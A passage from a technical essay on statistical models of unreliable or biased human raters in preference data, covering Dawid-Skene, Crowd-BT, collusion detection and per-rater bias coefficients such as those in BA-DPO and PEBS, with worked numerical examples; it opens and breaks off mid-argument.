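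Raykar and Yu also built an algorithm, SpEM, that removes spammers while it estimates the labels. It starts with a prior that each rater is a spammer, learns from the data how strong that prior should be for each rater, and drops the raters for whom it stays strong. In a simulation with 5 good raters, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, SpEM caught almost 90% of the spammers. Ordinary EM caught about 40% when the researchers flagged raters whose estimated α + β − 1 was within 0.05 of zero.

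Much of that gap comes from the cut-off. With 50 items for each true label, the estimate for a random clicker has a standard error of about 0.1 even if the analyst knows the true labels, so only about 38% of random clickers would fall within 0.05 of zero. A wider band would catch more of them but might also flag weak but honest raters. The simulated spammers also acted independently, which makes them much easier to detect than raters who share a motive.

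### Few ratings and hard items

A confusion matrix estimated from a dozen ratings is unreliable. *Partial pooling* addresses this by assuming that the raters' error rates come from a common distribution. The model pulls the estimates for a rater with few ratings towards the group average, but barely changes the estimates for a rater with thousands.

Paun and colleagues compared partial pooling with two simpler models. On the sentence-implication data, a model that gave every rater the same matrix labelled 89% of items correctly, separate matrices reached 92%, and partial pooling reached 93%. On the phrase game data, partial pooling reached only 89%, while separate matrices reached 94%. The researchers attribute this to the game having a handful of very good players and many much weaker ones, a mix that a single average described badly. A company with a few motive-driven raters among many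 honest ones may have the same problem, because pooling would make the few look more like everyone else.

The basic model also treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, tested this assumption by simulating new ratings from fitted models and comparing them with the real ones. Their data included thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay. The Dawid-Skene model failed the test. The only models to pass had a difficulty for each item and separate values of α and β for each rater. In their fullest model,

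P(correct) = λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^−δ(a − b))

where a is the rater's ability for that true label and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination δ sets how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones, and λ is the chance of guessing the answer.

Ignoring difficulty can make honest raters look as if they are colluding. Suppose two raters work independently, each is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard pairs, and half the pairs are hard. Both have an overall accuracy of 75%, so a model without difficulty predicts that they will make the same mistake on 6.25% of pairs. The actual rate is 10.25%.

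### Crowd-BT, a version for preference pairs

A true label of 0 or 1 cannot express how much better one response is. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead added a reliability η_k for each rater k to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. A fully reliable rater has η = 1, one who clicks at random has η = 0.5, and one who reverses every judgement has η = 0. If A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, then p = 69%, and a rater with η = 0.8 chooses A 61% of the time. This model, Crowd-BT, estimates the scores and the reliabilities together.

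Chen and colleagues tested the model on 12,728 comparisons of documents' reading difficulty, made by 624 people. It put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. Most of the raters were good, so there was little to correct.

In simulations with bad raters, when the average reliability was 0.33, Crowd-BT ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly if it started by assuming that everyone was reliable. Its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. When the researchers set each rater's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers, the figure rose to 89.7%.

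Crowd-BT needs a fair amount of data from each rater. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a replacement called BBQ, in which a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise chooses at random with equal odds. The two models' formulas are equivalent when q = 2η − 1, except that no value of q in BBQ represents a rater who reverses judgements. BBQ differs mainly in its fitting method, which uses prior distributions and an EM algorithm. On a set of image comparisons by unscreened raters, BBQ identified the best system in 61% of resampled datasets, compared with 32% for Crowd-BT and 24% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without rater quality. The three methods' full rankings were about equally close to the reference ranking, so BBQ's advantage was mostly in identifying the best system. Two of the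 researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation.

Another family of models gives each rater a noise level instead of a reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares both kinds. The noise-level model multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores by a number γ for each rater, so a rater with a small γ chooses almost at random. The choice of model matters for separating carelessness from indecision. When response A's score is higher by 0.8, a rater with γ = 0.58 chooses A 61% of the time, the same as a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8. When A's score is higher by 4, the noise-level rater chooses it 91% of the time and the Crowd-BT rater only 79%. The noise-level model should better describe an undecided rater, who makes most of their errors on close pairs, and Crowd-BT should better describe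 one who often doesn't read the responses.

### When the data determine the error rates

A parameter is *identifiable* if no two values would produce the same observed choices. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Dawid-Skene parameters are identifiable when at least three conditionally independent raters label enough of the same items and each rater's confusion matrix is non-singular. For two labels, non-singular means that the rater is not a spammer. Even then, the data do not determine which hidden label is which.

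The simplest case shows why three raters are enough. Suppose each rater has one accuracy, p_i, that is the same for both labels. If raters i and j agree at a rate g_ij, then

2g_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The raters in the earlier example have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two that involve the first rater and dividing by the third gives (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p_1 is either 0.9 or 0.1. The second solution reverses every label and makes all three raters worse than chance.

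Han and colleagues exclude the upside-down solution by requiring α + β > 1 for every rater. This is safe for a panel of dentists, but it prevents the model from finding a saboteur. Paun and colleagues instead use a small sample of known answers, about five for each class, to determine which hidden label corresponds to which class. This approach is better for an analyst who suspects sabotage, because it lets an individual rater fall below chance.

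Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. The 0.04 above comes from the agreement between the two weak raters, and with 100 shared items its standard error would be about 0.1. Preference datasets rarely have even that much overlap. In MultiPref, two raters share about 2.4 items on average. EM can still combine information across the whole dataset, but methods that rely on agreement rates between pairs of raters will work poorly. PluriHarms suits such methods better because all its raters scored the same prompts.

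### Three raters with the same bonus

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail when raters have motives. Suppose five people judge the same pairs of responses. Two are honest, and each independently picks the better response 90% of the time. The other three want a bonus and follow the same rule, such as "choose the response that recommends the sponsor's product". Their choices match the better response in exactly half of the pairs, so the rule is unrelated to merit.

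In a model with one hidden label, that label can represent either merit or the rule. If it represents merit, the honest raters have an accuracy of 0.9 and the rule-followers 0.5. If it represents the rule, the rule-followers have an accuracy of 1 and the honest raters 0.5. The table compares the agreement rates predicted under each interpretation with the actual rates.

| Raters compared | Actual agreement | Predicted with merit as the truth | Predicted with the rule as the truth |
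|---|---|---|---|
| Two rule-followers | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| The two honest raters | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule fits better than merit because it leaves only the agreement between the honest raters unexplained, while merit leaves three perfect agreements unexplained.

The likelihood confirms this. With the rule as the truth, every set of votes that occurs has probability 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, whose logarithm is −2.08. With merit as the truth, the rule-followers' votes contribute 0.5³ = 0.125. The honest raters' votes contribute 0.41 when they agree, which happens on 82% of items, and 0.09 when they disagree. The average log-likelihood per item is

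ln 0.125 + 0.82 × ln 0.41 + 0.18 × ln 0.09 = −3.24

After 100 items, the data are more than 10^50 times as likely if the true labels follow the rule as they are if the labels follow merit. Starting from the majority vote does not help, because the three rule-followers win every vote. The honest raters then have a spammer score of 0 and the rule-followers a score of 1. A company that used the score to clean its data would dismiss the two honest raters.

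This can happen even when most raters are honest. With four or five honest raters against the same three rule-followers, the rule still has the higher likelihood. Merit becomes more likely only with six, because raters who are right 90% of the time agree less closely than raters who copy a rule perfectly. The mistake is harder to notice when the rule often agrees with merit. If the two matched on 80% of pairs, taking the rule as the truth would give the honest raters an accuracy of 74%, so they would look mediocre instead of useless.

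### Finding raters who move together

Two people who were really guessing would agree about half the time, so the honest raters' 82% agreement is a sign that the model is incomplete. A model with two hidden labels, one for merit and one for the rule, would explain all the agreements in the table and raise the average log-likelihood to −1.86, but we could not tell from it which label was merit.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method for dependent raters that sorts them into groups before estimating the true labels. It measures how strongly each rater's answers correlate with every other rater's and groups raters with similar correlation patterns. It then assigns each group a hidden label, roughly its collective opinion, and estimates the true label from these hidden labels. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, methods that estimated the groups first were more accurate than the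 same methods without grouping.

In the five-rater example, grouping would count the three rule-followers as one opinion and the honest raters as another. The rule-followers would no longer outnumber the honest raters, but two opinions that agree half the time are too few to identify the truth, so the analyst would still need outside information to choose between them.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) develops a spectral test for deliberate collusion, based on how often raters agree with one another. If there are K possible labels, each honest rater can be described by a list of K² numbers, calculated from their confusion matrix and the frequency of each label. The agreement rate between two honest raters is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in their lists. In a full table of agreement rates among honest raters, each column is therefore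 a weighted sum of at most K² others, except on the diagonal, where each rater agrees with themselves 100% of the time. Colluding raters agree with one another in ways that do not fit this pattern.

The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the agreement rate for every two raters who share items.
2. Separate the table into a part with the simple structure and a small number of exceptions, which include the diagonal. This step can also fill in agreement rates for raters who share no items.
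3. Try to write each rater's column as a combination of a few others, and use the results to divide the raters into two groups.
4. Decide which group is honest, either by assuming that honest raters are the majority or by finding the group that contains one trusted rater.

The method then treats the suspect group's combined answer as the vote of one additional rater, so that any useful information in it survives.

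The method relies on strong assumptions. Honest raters must follow the Dawid-Skene model, do better than chance and have distinct error patterns. With K possible labels, there must be more than K² honest raters, because fewer would not give enough columns to test whether the simple structure holds. That means at least five for two labels and at least 26 for five labels. The colluders may coordinate in any way, but they must not see the honest raters' answers. With a trusted rater, the method could in principle tolerate a large majority of colluders, as long as there are still more than K² honest raters.

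Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on 60 simulated raters, each of whom gave one of three labels to about a fifth of 5,000 items. In one version of the test, colluders gave an agreed wrong answer on some items and the correct answer on the rest. When 30% of the raters colluded, the method identified them almost perfectly, and its labels stayed accurate however many items the colluders corrupted. The accuracy of ordinary Dawid-Skene labels fell quickly to about 50% as the proportion of colluders grew.

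In a harder version, the colluders made ordinary, independent mistakes on the items they were not corrupting. When they corrupted only a small share of items, the method put all raters in one group and detected none of the colluders. The researchers also tested the method on six real datasets, still with simulated attacks. It beat its competitors for most proportions of colluders, but its accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10% of raters colluded.

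The harder version resembles a rater who promotes a side, because the lean affects only a few prompts. The test is therefore weakest against one of the motives that matter most. If enough raters judged the prompts that concern the suspected interest, an analyst could run the test on those prompts alone, where the lean would affect a larger share of the answers.

The five-rater example has only two honest raters, and the test needs at least five. Even with more raters, relying on the majority would pick the wrong group whenever rule-followers outnumbered honest raters, so using a trusted rater is safer. A distinct group also doesn't prove a motive. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people with similar training may respond similarly, and a shared taste would have the same effect.

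### Preferences without a true answer

All these models assume that each item has a correct label. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective truth does not always exist, and note that labels can be subjective in medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic judgement. The same is true of many comparisons of chatbot answers. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to such data still produces a "true" label for each item and an accuracy for each rater, but the label is only the hidden variable that best explains the raters' agreements.

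Suppose ten sincere people compare pairs of answers that are equally good except that one is longer. Seven choose the longer answer 80% of the time and three choose the shorter one 80% of the time, all independently. If the model starts from majority votes, as is usual, it will label the longer answer as better. It will give the seven an accuracy of 0.8 and the three an accuracy of 0.2, then reverse the votes of the three. When all ten follow their usual preference, the longer answer wins by seven votes to three, but the model treats all ten votes as evidence for it and puts the odds at 4^10, or about a million to one. No test of fit would detect the problem, because the votes are conditionally independent, exactly as the model assumes.

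Whether this is a mistake depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. If they are applying the designers' preferences, the true answer is what the designers would choose, and a few pairs judged by the designers can tie the hidden label to it. If they are supplying evidence, the model makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether a program runs. If they have authority of their own, the model shifts voting weight from a minority to the majority.

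For the same reason, an estimate of a rater's quality needs independent support before anyone treats it as a measure of diligence. Aczel and colleagues found that their quality estimates correlated with how often raters agreed with the final ranking, at 0.55 among 50 screened raters and 0.72 among 62 unscreened ones. They take this as validation, but some correlation is almost guaranteed, because the model raises a rater's quality estimate when their choices match its current ranking and gives raters with higher estimates more influence over the next ranking. The correlation would appear whether the raters with the lowest estimates were careless or just had unusual taste.

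Testing how well a model predicts held-out ratings doesn't solve this problem either, though Paun and colleagues suggest it as a check when the gold standard is doubtful. In the five-rater example, the model that treats the bonus rule as the truth would also predict new votes better than the model that treats merit as the truth.

Some researchers use rater parameters to preserve disagreement instead of correcting it. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a dataset of mental health tasks, some deliberately ambiguous, annotated by clinicians. It adds terms for each annotator to a Bradley-Terry model, which let the model combine one clinician's judgements across many questions while keeping differences between clinicians that could decide a close case. A model for detecting motives can also estimate how strongly each rater favours a particular feature, such as length, so that it no longer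 has to treat a minority taste as error.

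## Fitting a reward model for each rater

A rater who favours long answers makes systematic errors. This bias makes the rater more accurate when the longer answer is better and less accurate when the shorter one is, and it has no effect when both are the same length. A *per-rater reward model* can represent the bias because it gives each rater their own parameters, as well as giving each response a score that all raters share.

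### Why a tilt is not an error rate

Crowd-BT assigns each rater a reliability, and a rater with low reliability often reports the opposite of the Bradley-Terry judgement. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the same formula to train language models and estimates the reliabilities with the EM algorithm.

The table shows why a reliability poorly describes a rater's tilt. In every pair, one response is better by 0.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the table gives the probability that a rater chooses it. The tilted rater adds 1.2 to the score of any long response. On pairs of unequal length, a rater with a reliability of 0.87 has the same average accuracy as the tilted rater if the long response is better in half of the pairs.

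| Pair | No tilt | Reliability of 0.87 | Tilt of 1.2 towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long response is better | 69% | 64% | 88% |
| The short response is better | 69% | 64% | 40% |
| Both have the same length | 69% | 64% | 69% |

The tilted rater is as good as other raters at comparing responses of the same length. An analyst who fits a reliability parameter for each rater would discount those sound judgements along with the rest, and would not learn that length was biasing the rater.

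The error-rate model does even worse when most raters lean the same way, because the minority then look unreliable, as the ten sincere raters did in the previous section.

### A coefficient on a declared feature

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each rater a coefficient on a feature that the analyst declares in advance. Their formula comes from BARP, a method for ranking items from paired comparisons that Ferrara, Bonchi and others published in 2024:

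P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)))

Here r is the shared score, δ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it, and θ_k is rater k's coefficient. The coefficient works like the preference for the left-hand response in the position check, but it applies to the feature instead of the side of the screen.

If both responses are long, or both are short, δ_A − δ_B is zero and the coefficient θ_k drops out, so those pairs help estimate only the shared score. If only one response is long, the log-odds of choosing it are the score difference plus θ_k, so the analyst can use these pairs to estimate θ_k once they have an estimate of the score difference.

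Suppose a reward model has learned from same-length pairs that accuracy and clarity raise the score. In a group of pairs with different lengths, it scores the long response 0.5 lower than the short one. One rater chooses the long response in 60% of these pairs. The log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so the rater's length coefficient is θ = 0.41 + 0.5 = 0.91. A second rater chooses the long response in 38%, which is what the scores alone predict, so θ is about 0. The model can't learn from same-length pairs whether length itself adds merit, so the votes determine the difference between the two raters' coefficients but not what θ an unbiased rater would have.

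Fitting the model requires both kinds of pair, and the definition of the feature determines how many there are of each. In MultiPref, the dataset with 227 raters, defining "long" as longer than the other response would make 99.5% of comparisons mixed and leave almost none for estimating the score. Ferrara and colleagues therefore call a response long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, which makes 58.7% of the judgements mixed.

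If the model predicts that a rater will choose the long response in a mixed pair with probability p, the pair contributes p(1 − p) to the information about that rater's coefficient. This contribution is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. If the scores are known, n mixed pairs contribute at most n/4, so the sampling variance of the estimate is at least 4/n.

### Shrinking a rater's estimate towards the group

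With few pairs, a rater can get a large coefficient by luck. Partial pooling corrects for this by *shrinkage*, which replaces the raw estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the group mean. If τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of one rater's estimate, then

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

estimate = weight × raw estimate + (1 − weight) × group mean

Suppose the group mean is 0.4, the variance between raters is 0.25, and one rater has a raw coefficient of 1.2. That rater would choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 77% of the time. The table uses a sampling variance of 4/n.

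| Mixed pairs | Sampling variance | Weight | Shrunken estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.45 to 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.71 | −0.06 to 1.48 |

With 40 pairs, the range lies just above the group mean, which is some evidence that this rater leans further than most. With 10 pairs, the same raw estimate is compatible with no lean. Both adjusted estimates are slightly too high, because the variance is 4/n only when the rater is equally likely to choose either response. At a coefficient of 1.2, the variance is closer to 5.6/n, which lowers the estimates to 0.91 with 40 pairs and 0.65 with 10.

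The variance between raters must also be estimated from the data. Raw estimates vary more than the true coefficients because they include sampling noise. If the raw estimates of many raters with 40 pairs each have a variance of 0.35, subtracting the sampling variance of 0.10 gives an estimated variance between raters of 0.25.

Real datasets are often near the lower end of what this calculation requires. After Ferrara and colleagues dropped ties, MultiPref had about 136 judgements per rater. With the same variance between raters, the roughly 80 that were mixed for length give a weight of 0.83, and the roughly 36 that were mixed for Markdown formatting give 0.69. Many raters made far fewer judgements than average, so the group mean would outweigh their own choices.

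If a rater chooses the long response in every mixed pair, the raw estimate of that rater's coefficient is infinite. A partial pooling model that fits all the coefficients together avoids this.

### PEBS and 1,394 PRISM raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested shrinkage on 1,394 participants from PRISM, who had each given between 6 and 144 scores. PRISM participants scored responses from 0 to 100, so the model predicts a score instead of a choice:

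score = α_j × r + β_j + noise

Here r is the output of a single reward model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset β_j measures how generous rater j is, and the slope α_j measures how much the rater's scores rise when r rises by one. PEBS fits a separate line for each rater, estimates how much the true slopes and offsets vary between raters, and shrinks each rater's fitted slope and offset towards the average. It leaves the reward model unchanged.

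The amount of shrinkage depends heavily on how many scores a rater gave. Raj estimated that raters' offsets have a variance of 115.7 and that the noise has a variance of about 552. By the formula above, the weight on a rater's own offset is 0.56 if they gave 6 scores and 0.97 if they gave 144.

Raj then predicted scores left out of the fitting. With one line for all raters, the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical prediction error, was 25.52 points. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% lower than with the common line. The improvement was 7.55% when PEBS predicted later scores from earlier ones and 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations.

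Shrinking offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from PEBS therefore came mostly from accounting for how some PRISM raters give higher scores than others.

PEBS doesn't help predict which of two responses a rater prefers, because adding the same offset to both scores or multiplying both by the same positive slope leaves their order unchanged. The model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without PEBS.

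Raj argues that the correction still matters because training uses the size of score differences as well as their order. A measure of fit that depends on size improved by 5.7% on held-out pairs, although the typical pair hardly changed. This improvement must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels when we subtract one of a rater's scores from another. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

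The same cancellation limits what PEBS can reveal about motives. A generous rater is generous to both responses, so the generosity favours neither. To check whether raters in PRISM favour a suspected feature, an analyst would have to add a term for that feature to each rater's line and shrink its coefficient in the same way.

PEBS also had several failures:

- **Very few scores.** PEBS beat the common line once a rater had given at least five scores, but did worse than it at around three. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 scores to break even.
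- **Unusual raters.** Predictions became worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters, because those with few scores and extreme views lose the most when an estimate moves towards the average.
- **Other reward models.** On HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores responses on qualities such as coherence and verbosity, Raj treated five qualities as if they were five raters. With reward models trained on coherence, the error in predicting coherence fell by 42% when the underlying model was Phi-3-medium, but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The outputs of the two failing models had collapsed into a narrow range, though Raj does not claim that this caused the failure.
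- **Choices instead of scores.** On MultiPref, a formula that had predicted the gain on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points forecast 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. MultiPref records comparisons on a five-point scale, which do not fit the normal distributions that PEBS assumes.

The HelpSteer2 results show that the method can depend on the underlying reward model, but they provide little evidence about human raters. The MultiPref result matters more here, because most rating work for RLHF consists of comparisons. PEBS did transfer to the harmfulness scores in PluriHarms, where it reduced the error by 9.66%.

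### BA-DPO and planted biases

BA-DPO adds the per-rater coefficient to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), where a response's score depends on how much training has raised the model's probability of producing it. If raters favour long responses, ordinary DPO can fit their choices only by making long responses more likely. BA-DPO can instead fit those choices by adjusting the raters' coefficients, which the company discards after training.

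The coefficient changes how much the model learns from each choice. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, a choice between two responses of the same length has a weight of 0.5. For a rater with a coefficient of 1.2, choosing the longer response has a weight of 0.23, and choosing the shorter one has a weight of 0.77. The model therefore learns more than three times as much from a choice that goes against the rater's lean as from one that follows it.

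To test whether the method recovers real coefficients, Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 raters with known biases. The raters judged 7,177 pairs of chatbot responses, with four votes per pair. The responses had signatures with first names that suggested a gender (woman or man) and a race (black or white). Each rater had one coefficient for gender and one for race, with averages near 1.0.

The dataset had three kinds of pair:

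- In 2,887 pairs, the two responses differed in quality but were both unsigned or had the same name, so the votes depended only on quality.
- In 1,462 pairs, the same response appeared twice under two names, so quality was equal and the votes depended only on the raters' biases.
- In 2,828 pairs, both the quality and the name differed.

The estimated coefficients correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. They also predicted new votes as accurately as the planted ones did, at about 75% accuracy for both features. The estimates were less accurate for the size of the coefficients than for their order across raters. The raters were split into three classes of 20, with average planted coefficients for race of 2.62, −0.34 and 1.11. The average estimates were 1.90, −0.22 and 0.83, roughly a quarter to a third too small in magnitude.

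The researchers measured how likely each trained model was to sign with a given kind of name. A model with half a billion parameters began with a 49.8% chance of signing with a woman's name. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96.4%, while BA-DPO with a single coefficient for all raters raised it to only 54.9%. BA-DPO therefore removed (96.4 − 54.9) / (96.4 − 49.8) = 89% of the shift. The share removed ranged from 81% to 95% across both features, the two main versions of the method, and two models (this one and an eight-billion-parameter model).

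The lowest figures were for race in the small model. One class of raters had the opposite bias on race, so votes partly cancelled out, which lowered the shared coefficient to between 0.62 and 0.68, although the average planted bias was 1.13. The language model learned some of the remaining bias.

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated votes followed exactly the formula that BA-DPO fits, and each rater gave over 400 votes for training, about 36% of them mixed on any one feature. A real rater's lean might vary with the topic or disappear when one answer is obviously wrong, and a constant coefficient would not capture either pattern.

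The MultiPref test used real raters, whose true coefficients are unknown, so the researchers could only measure the effect on the trained model. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With BA-DPO they averaged 335 to 341 tokens, which is 45–51% less added length. The reduction was 46–50% for the larger model.

The half that remained could be bias that BA-DPO failed to remove, or extra length that made answers better. The researchers tested this by checking how well each trained model predicted raters' choices on new pairs. A model that has learned a bias towards length should predict mixed pairs better than same-length pairs. For the small model, the advantage was 12.6 percentage points after DPO and between 0.1 and 1.9 after BA-DPO. For the larger one, it fell from 9.5 points to between 3.4 and 4.6. This suggests that much of the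 remaining extra length does not come from the bias, at least in the small model. But a response with 1.4 times as many words as the other in its pair does not count as long, so BA-DPO could still learn to favour length from such pairs.

A version of BA-DPO with one coefficient for the whole group produced almost the same language model as the version with a group mean and a deviation for each rater. A language model's input doesn't identify who will judge its answers, so the model can learn the lean that raters share but not the differences between them. A company can therefore correct its model without rater identities, but it needs them to find out which raters lean furthest.

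Giving each rater a free coefficient, with no common mean, worked badly. On MultiPref it removed only 17% of the added length, and assigning the votes to raters at random gave almost the same result. A free coefficient changes only when training reaches one of that rater's mixed pairs, whereas every mixed pair updates a common mean. The free coefficients therefore changed too slowly, and the language model learned the bias first.

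### Corrections that missed the bias

Ferrara and colleagues compared BA-DPO with two methods designed to reduce length bias. R-DPO subtracts a penalty for each extra token and removed 77–89% of the added length. But the resulting models predicted raters' choices about four points worse on mixed pairs than on same-length pairs, so the penalty had turned a bias towards length into a bias against it. A fixed penalty cannot adjust to how strongly the raters prefer longer answers. SamPO evens out the number of tokens that count towards each response's score in training. Its models wrote longer answers than DPO's, probably because SamPO corrects a fault in how DPO handles length rather than the raters' own preference.

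Group-DRO addresses disagreement by giving more weight to whichever group of raters the model fits worst. It removed 4–18% of the shift towards the favoured names and none of the added length. Giving one group more weight does little to reduce a bias that all the groups share.

The comparison is limited because the researchers wrote their own versions of Group-DRO and of a hidden-group method. They also reduced R-DPO's penalty because the published setting produced very short answers. Still, the failures fit the reasoning behind the coefficient model, which is that a correction has to target the feature that raters favour and base its strength on their choices.

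### Reading a high coefficient

Ana and Ben made identical choices, so they get the same coefficient, even though Ana gave her sincere view and Ben wanted a bonus. If we treat their pairs as otherwise evenly matched, the coefficient is ln(80 / 20) = 1.39. More pairs would make this estimate more precise but would not distinguish Ana from Ben, as long as Ben kept predicting the reviewer in the same way.

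The word "bias" in papers on these models can obscure this. Ferrara and colleagues decide that a preference for length counts as bias when they declare length as the feature, and the coefficient measures only how strong that preference is.

Comparing each rater with the group average can also mislead. Caro, who always clicks on the left, has a length coefficient of 0. The average for the three raters is 0.92, so Ana and Ben are 0.46 above it and Caro is 0.92 below. An analyst looking for the rater furthest from the average would pick Caro and wrongly conclude that she dislikes length. And if everyone in a group responds to the same bonus, nobody will stand out from the average.

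Coefficients are more useful when the feature matches a specific suspicion. For the rater who owns shares in a drug company, the analyst could declare the feature "favours the company's drug". If 50 of the rater's 1,000 pairs contain one response that favours the drug and one that does not, the coefficient depends only on those 50, so the rater's good work on cooking and tax law doesn't dilute it. If the variance between raters is 0.25, the rater's own estimate would get a weight of 0.76. A high coefficient could still reflect a sincere belief that the drug is good, but it would identify the choices that need explaining.

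### Features nobody declared

A coefficient can also be high because of a feature the analyst left out. Suppose a rater likes Markdown formatting, with a coefficient of 1.0, and is indifferent to length. In 60% of the pairs that differ in length, only the long response has Markdown, and in the other 40% the formatting is the same. If the responses are otherwise equal, the rater chooses the long one in 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50% = 64% of these pairs. A model that includes only length would give this rater a length coefficient of 0.57.

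Declaring both features solves the problem if enough pairs differ in one but not the other. If every long response had Markdown and no short one did, the data could not separate a preference for length from a preference for Markdown.

When Ferrara and colleagues declared only gender in the experiment with signatures, omitting race, the trained model's bias towards black-coded names remained almost as strong as under DPO. The correction for gender also became much weaker, removing 28% of the shift instead of 89%. The model had concentrated its signatures on the names of black women, so the undeclared preference for race kept much of the preference for gender in place.

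Correcting for one feature that raters like can also push the model toward another. With R-DPO's published penalty, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their original length, but 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 62% under DPO.

An analyst should therefore begin with a list of plausible features, such as length, formatting, confidence, flattery and any content linked to a known interest. Each feature adds a coefficient per rater and needs its own mixed pairs, so a long list needs a lot of data. If a program can't read a feature from the text, as with subtle support for a political position, someone has to label the responses, and that person may have a stake as well.

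### Letting the data form the groups

Some methods avoid declaring features by looking for groups of raters who choose alike. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each rater belongs to one of a small number of hidden types, and that each type has its own preferences. Their method, EM-DPO, trains a separate language model for each type with the same two-step approach as Dawid and Skene:

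1. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each type from how well that type's model predicts the rater's choices.
2. Retrain each type's model on all the choices, giving most weight to raters who probably belong to that type.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater. One type's model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 0.7, and the other's gives 0.5. The probability that the rater belongs to the first type is 73% after three choices and 97% after ten.

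The researchers also prove that such groups can be impossible to detect from ordinary comparisons. For example, if half of all raters strongly prefer long responses, the other half prefer short ones equally strongly, and each rater judges a single pair, the long response wins half the time. The same would happen if nobody cared about length, so hiring more raters does not help detect the groups.

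Offering three responses can reveal the split. Suppose the lengths are −1, 0 and 1, and the coefficient on length is 2 for half the raters and −2 for the other half. Raters who don't care about length would choose the medium response a third of the time, but only 12% of the divided population chooses it, because almost everyone wants the shortest or the longest. More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues use a result from economics to show that choices among three or more options can identify the whole distribution of preferences, if the options vary enough and preferences depend on the features in a simple additive way.

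The researchers say the problem with pairs applies to any finite number of choices per rater, but their example depends on each rater making only one. If each rater chose twice between a long and a short response, raters in the divided population would choose the same length both times in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for indifferent raters. Commercial raters usually judge many pairs, so recording which rater made each choice already provides much of the information a third option would add.

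EM-DPO performed poorly when Ferrara and colleagues tried their own version of it on their 60 simulated raters. They correctly set the number of types to three, but the method assigned 54 to 58 of the raters to a single type. It removed about 9% of the shift towards women's names. It removed 61% of the shift for race, but only because the final mixture included a model with the opposite bias. All three types of rater favoured women's names, so no division of the raters could have isolated that preference.

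Grouping users has worked better elsewhere. In Raj's comparison on PRISM, P-GenRM, which groups users around prototypes it learns from the data, reduced prediction error on held-out conversations by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS.

Hidden groups are most useful for finding features that nobody thought to declare. If a model puts 12 raters in a group of their own, the analyst can read the pairs on which they differ from everyone else, guess which feature they favour, and estimate a coefficient for it on new pairs. The original pairs would exaggerate their preference, because the model grouped these raters based on their unusual choices in that data.

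The raters in such a group may agree because they share a sincere taste or because they earn the same bonus, and what a company should do with the group depends on the reason. Chidambaram and colleagues want a single model that is fair to every group, so they measure how much each group loses compared with a model trained for it alone, and then minimize the largest loss. This protects a minority with sincere views, but it would also protect a small group of raters paid to recommend a sponsor's product.

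## When choices cannot reveal a motive

Length coefficients fitted to raters' choices alone can show whether one rater favours long answers more than another does, but only when common comparisons link those raters. They cannot show whether the raters as a group favour long answers more than length warrants, or why any rater favours them.

### The lean that all raters share

In the per-rater model, the log-odds that rater k prefers A to B are

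r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)

where θ_k is the rater's coefficient and δ marks the responses that have the feature. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the choices leave the average coefficient open. The proof moves an arbitrary amount c from the coefficients to the scores:

1. Add c to the score of every response that has the feature. The score difference becomes r(A) − r(B) + c(δ_A − δ_B).
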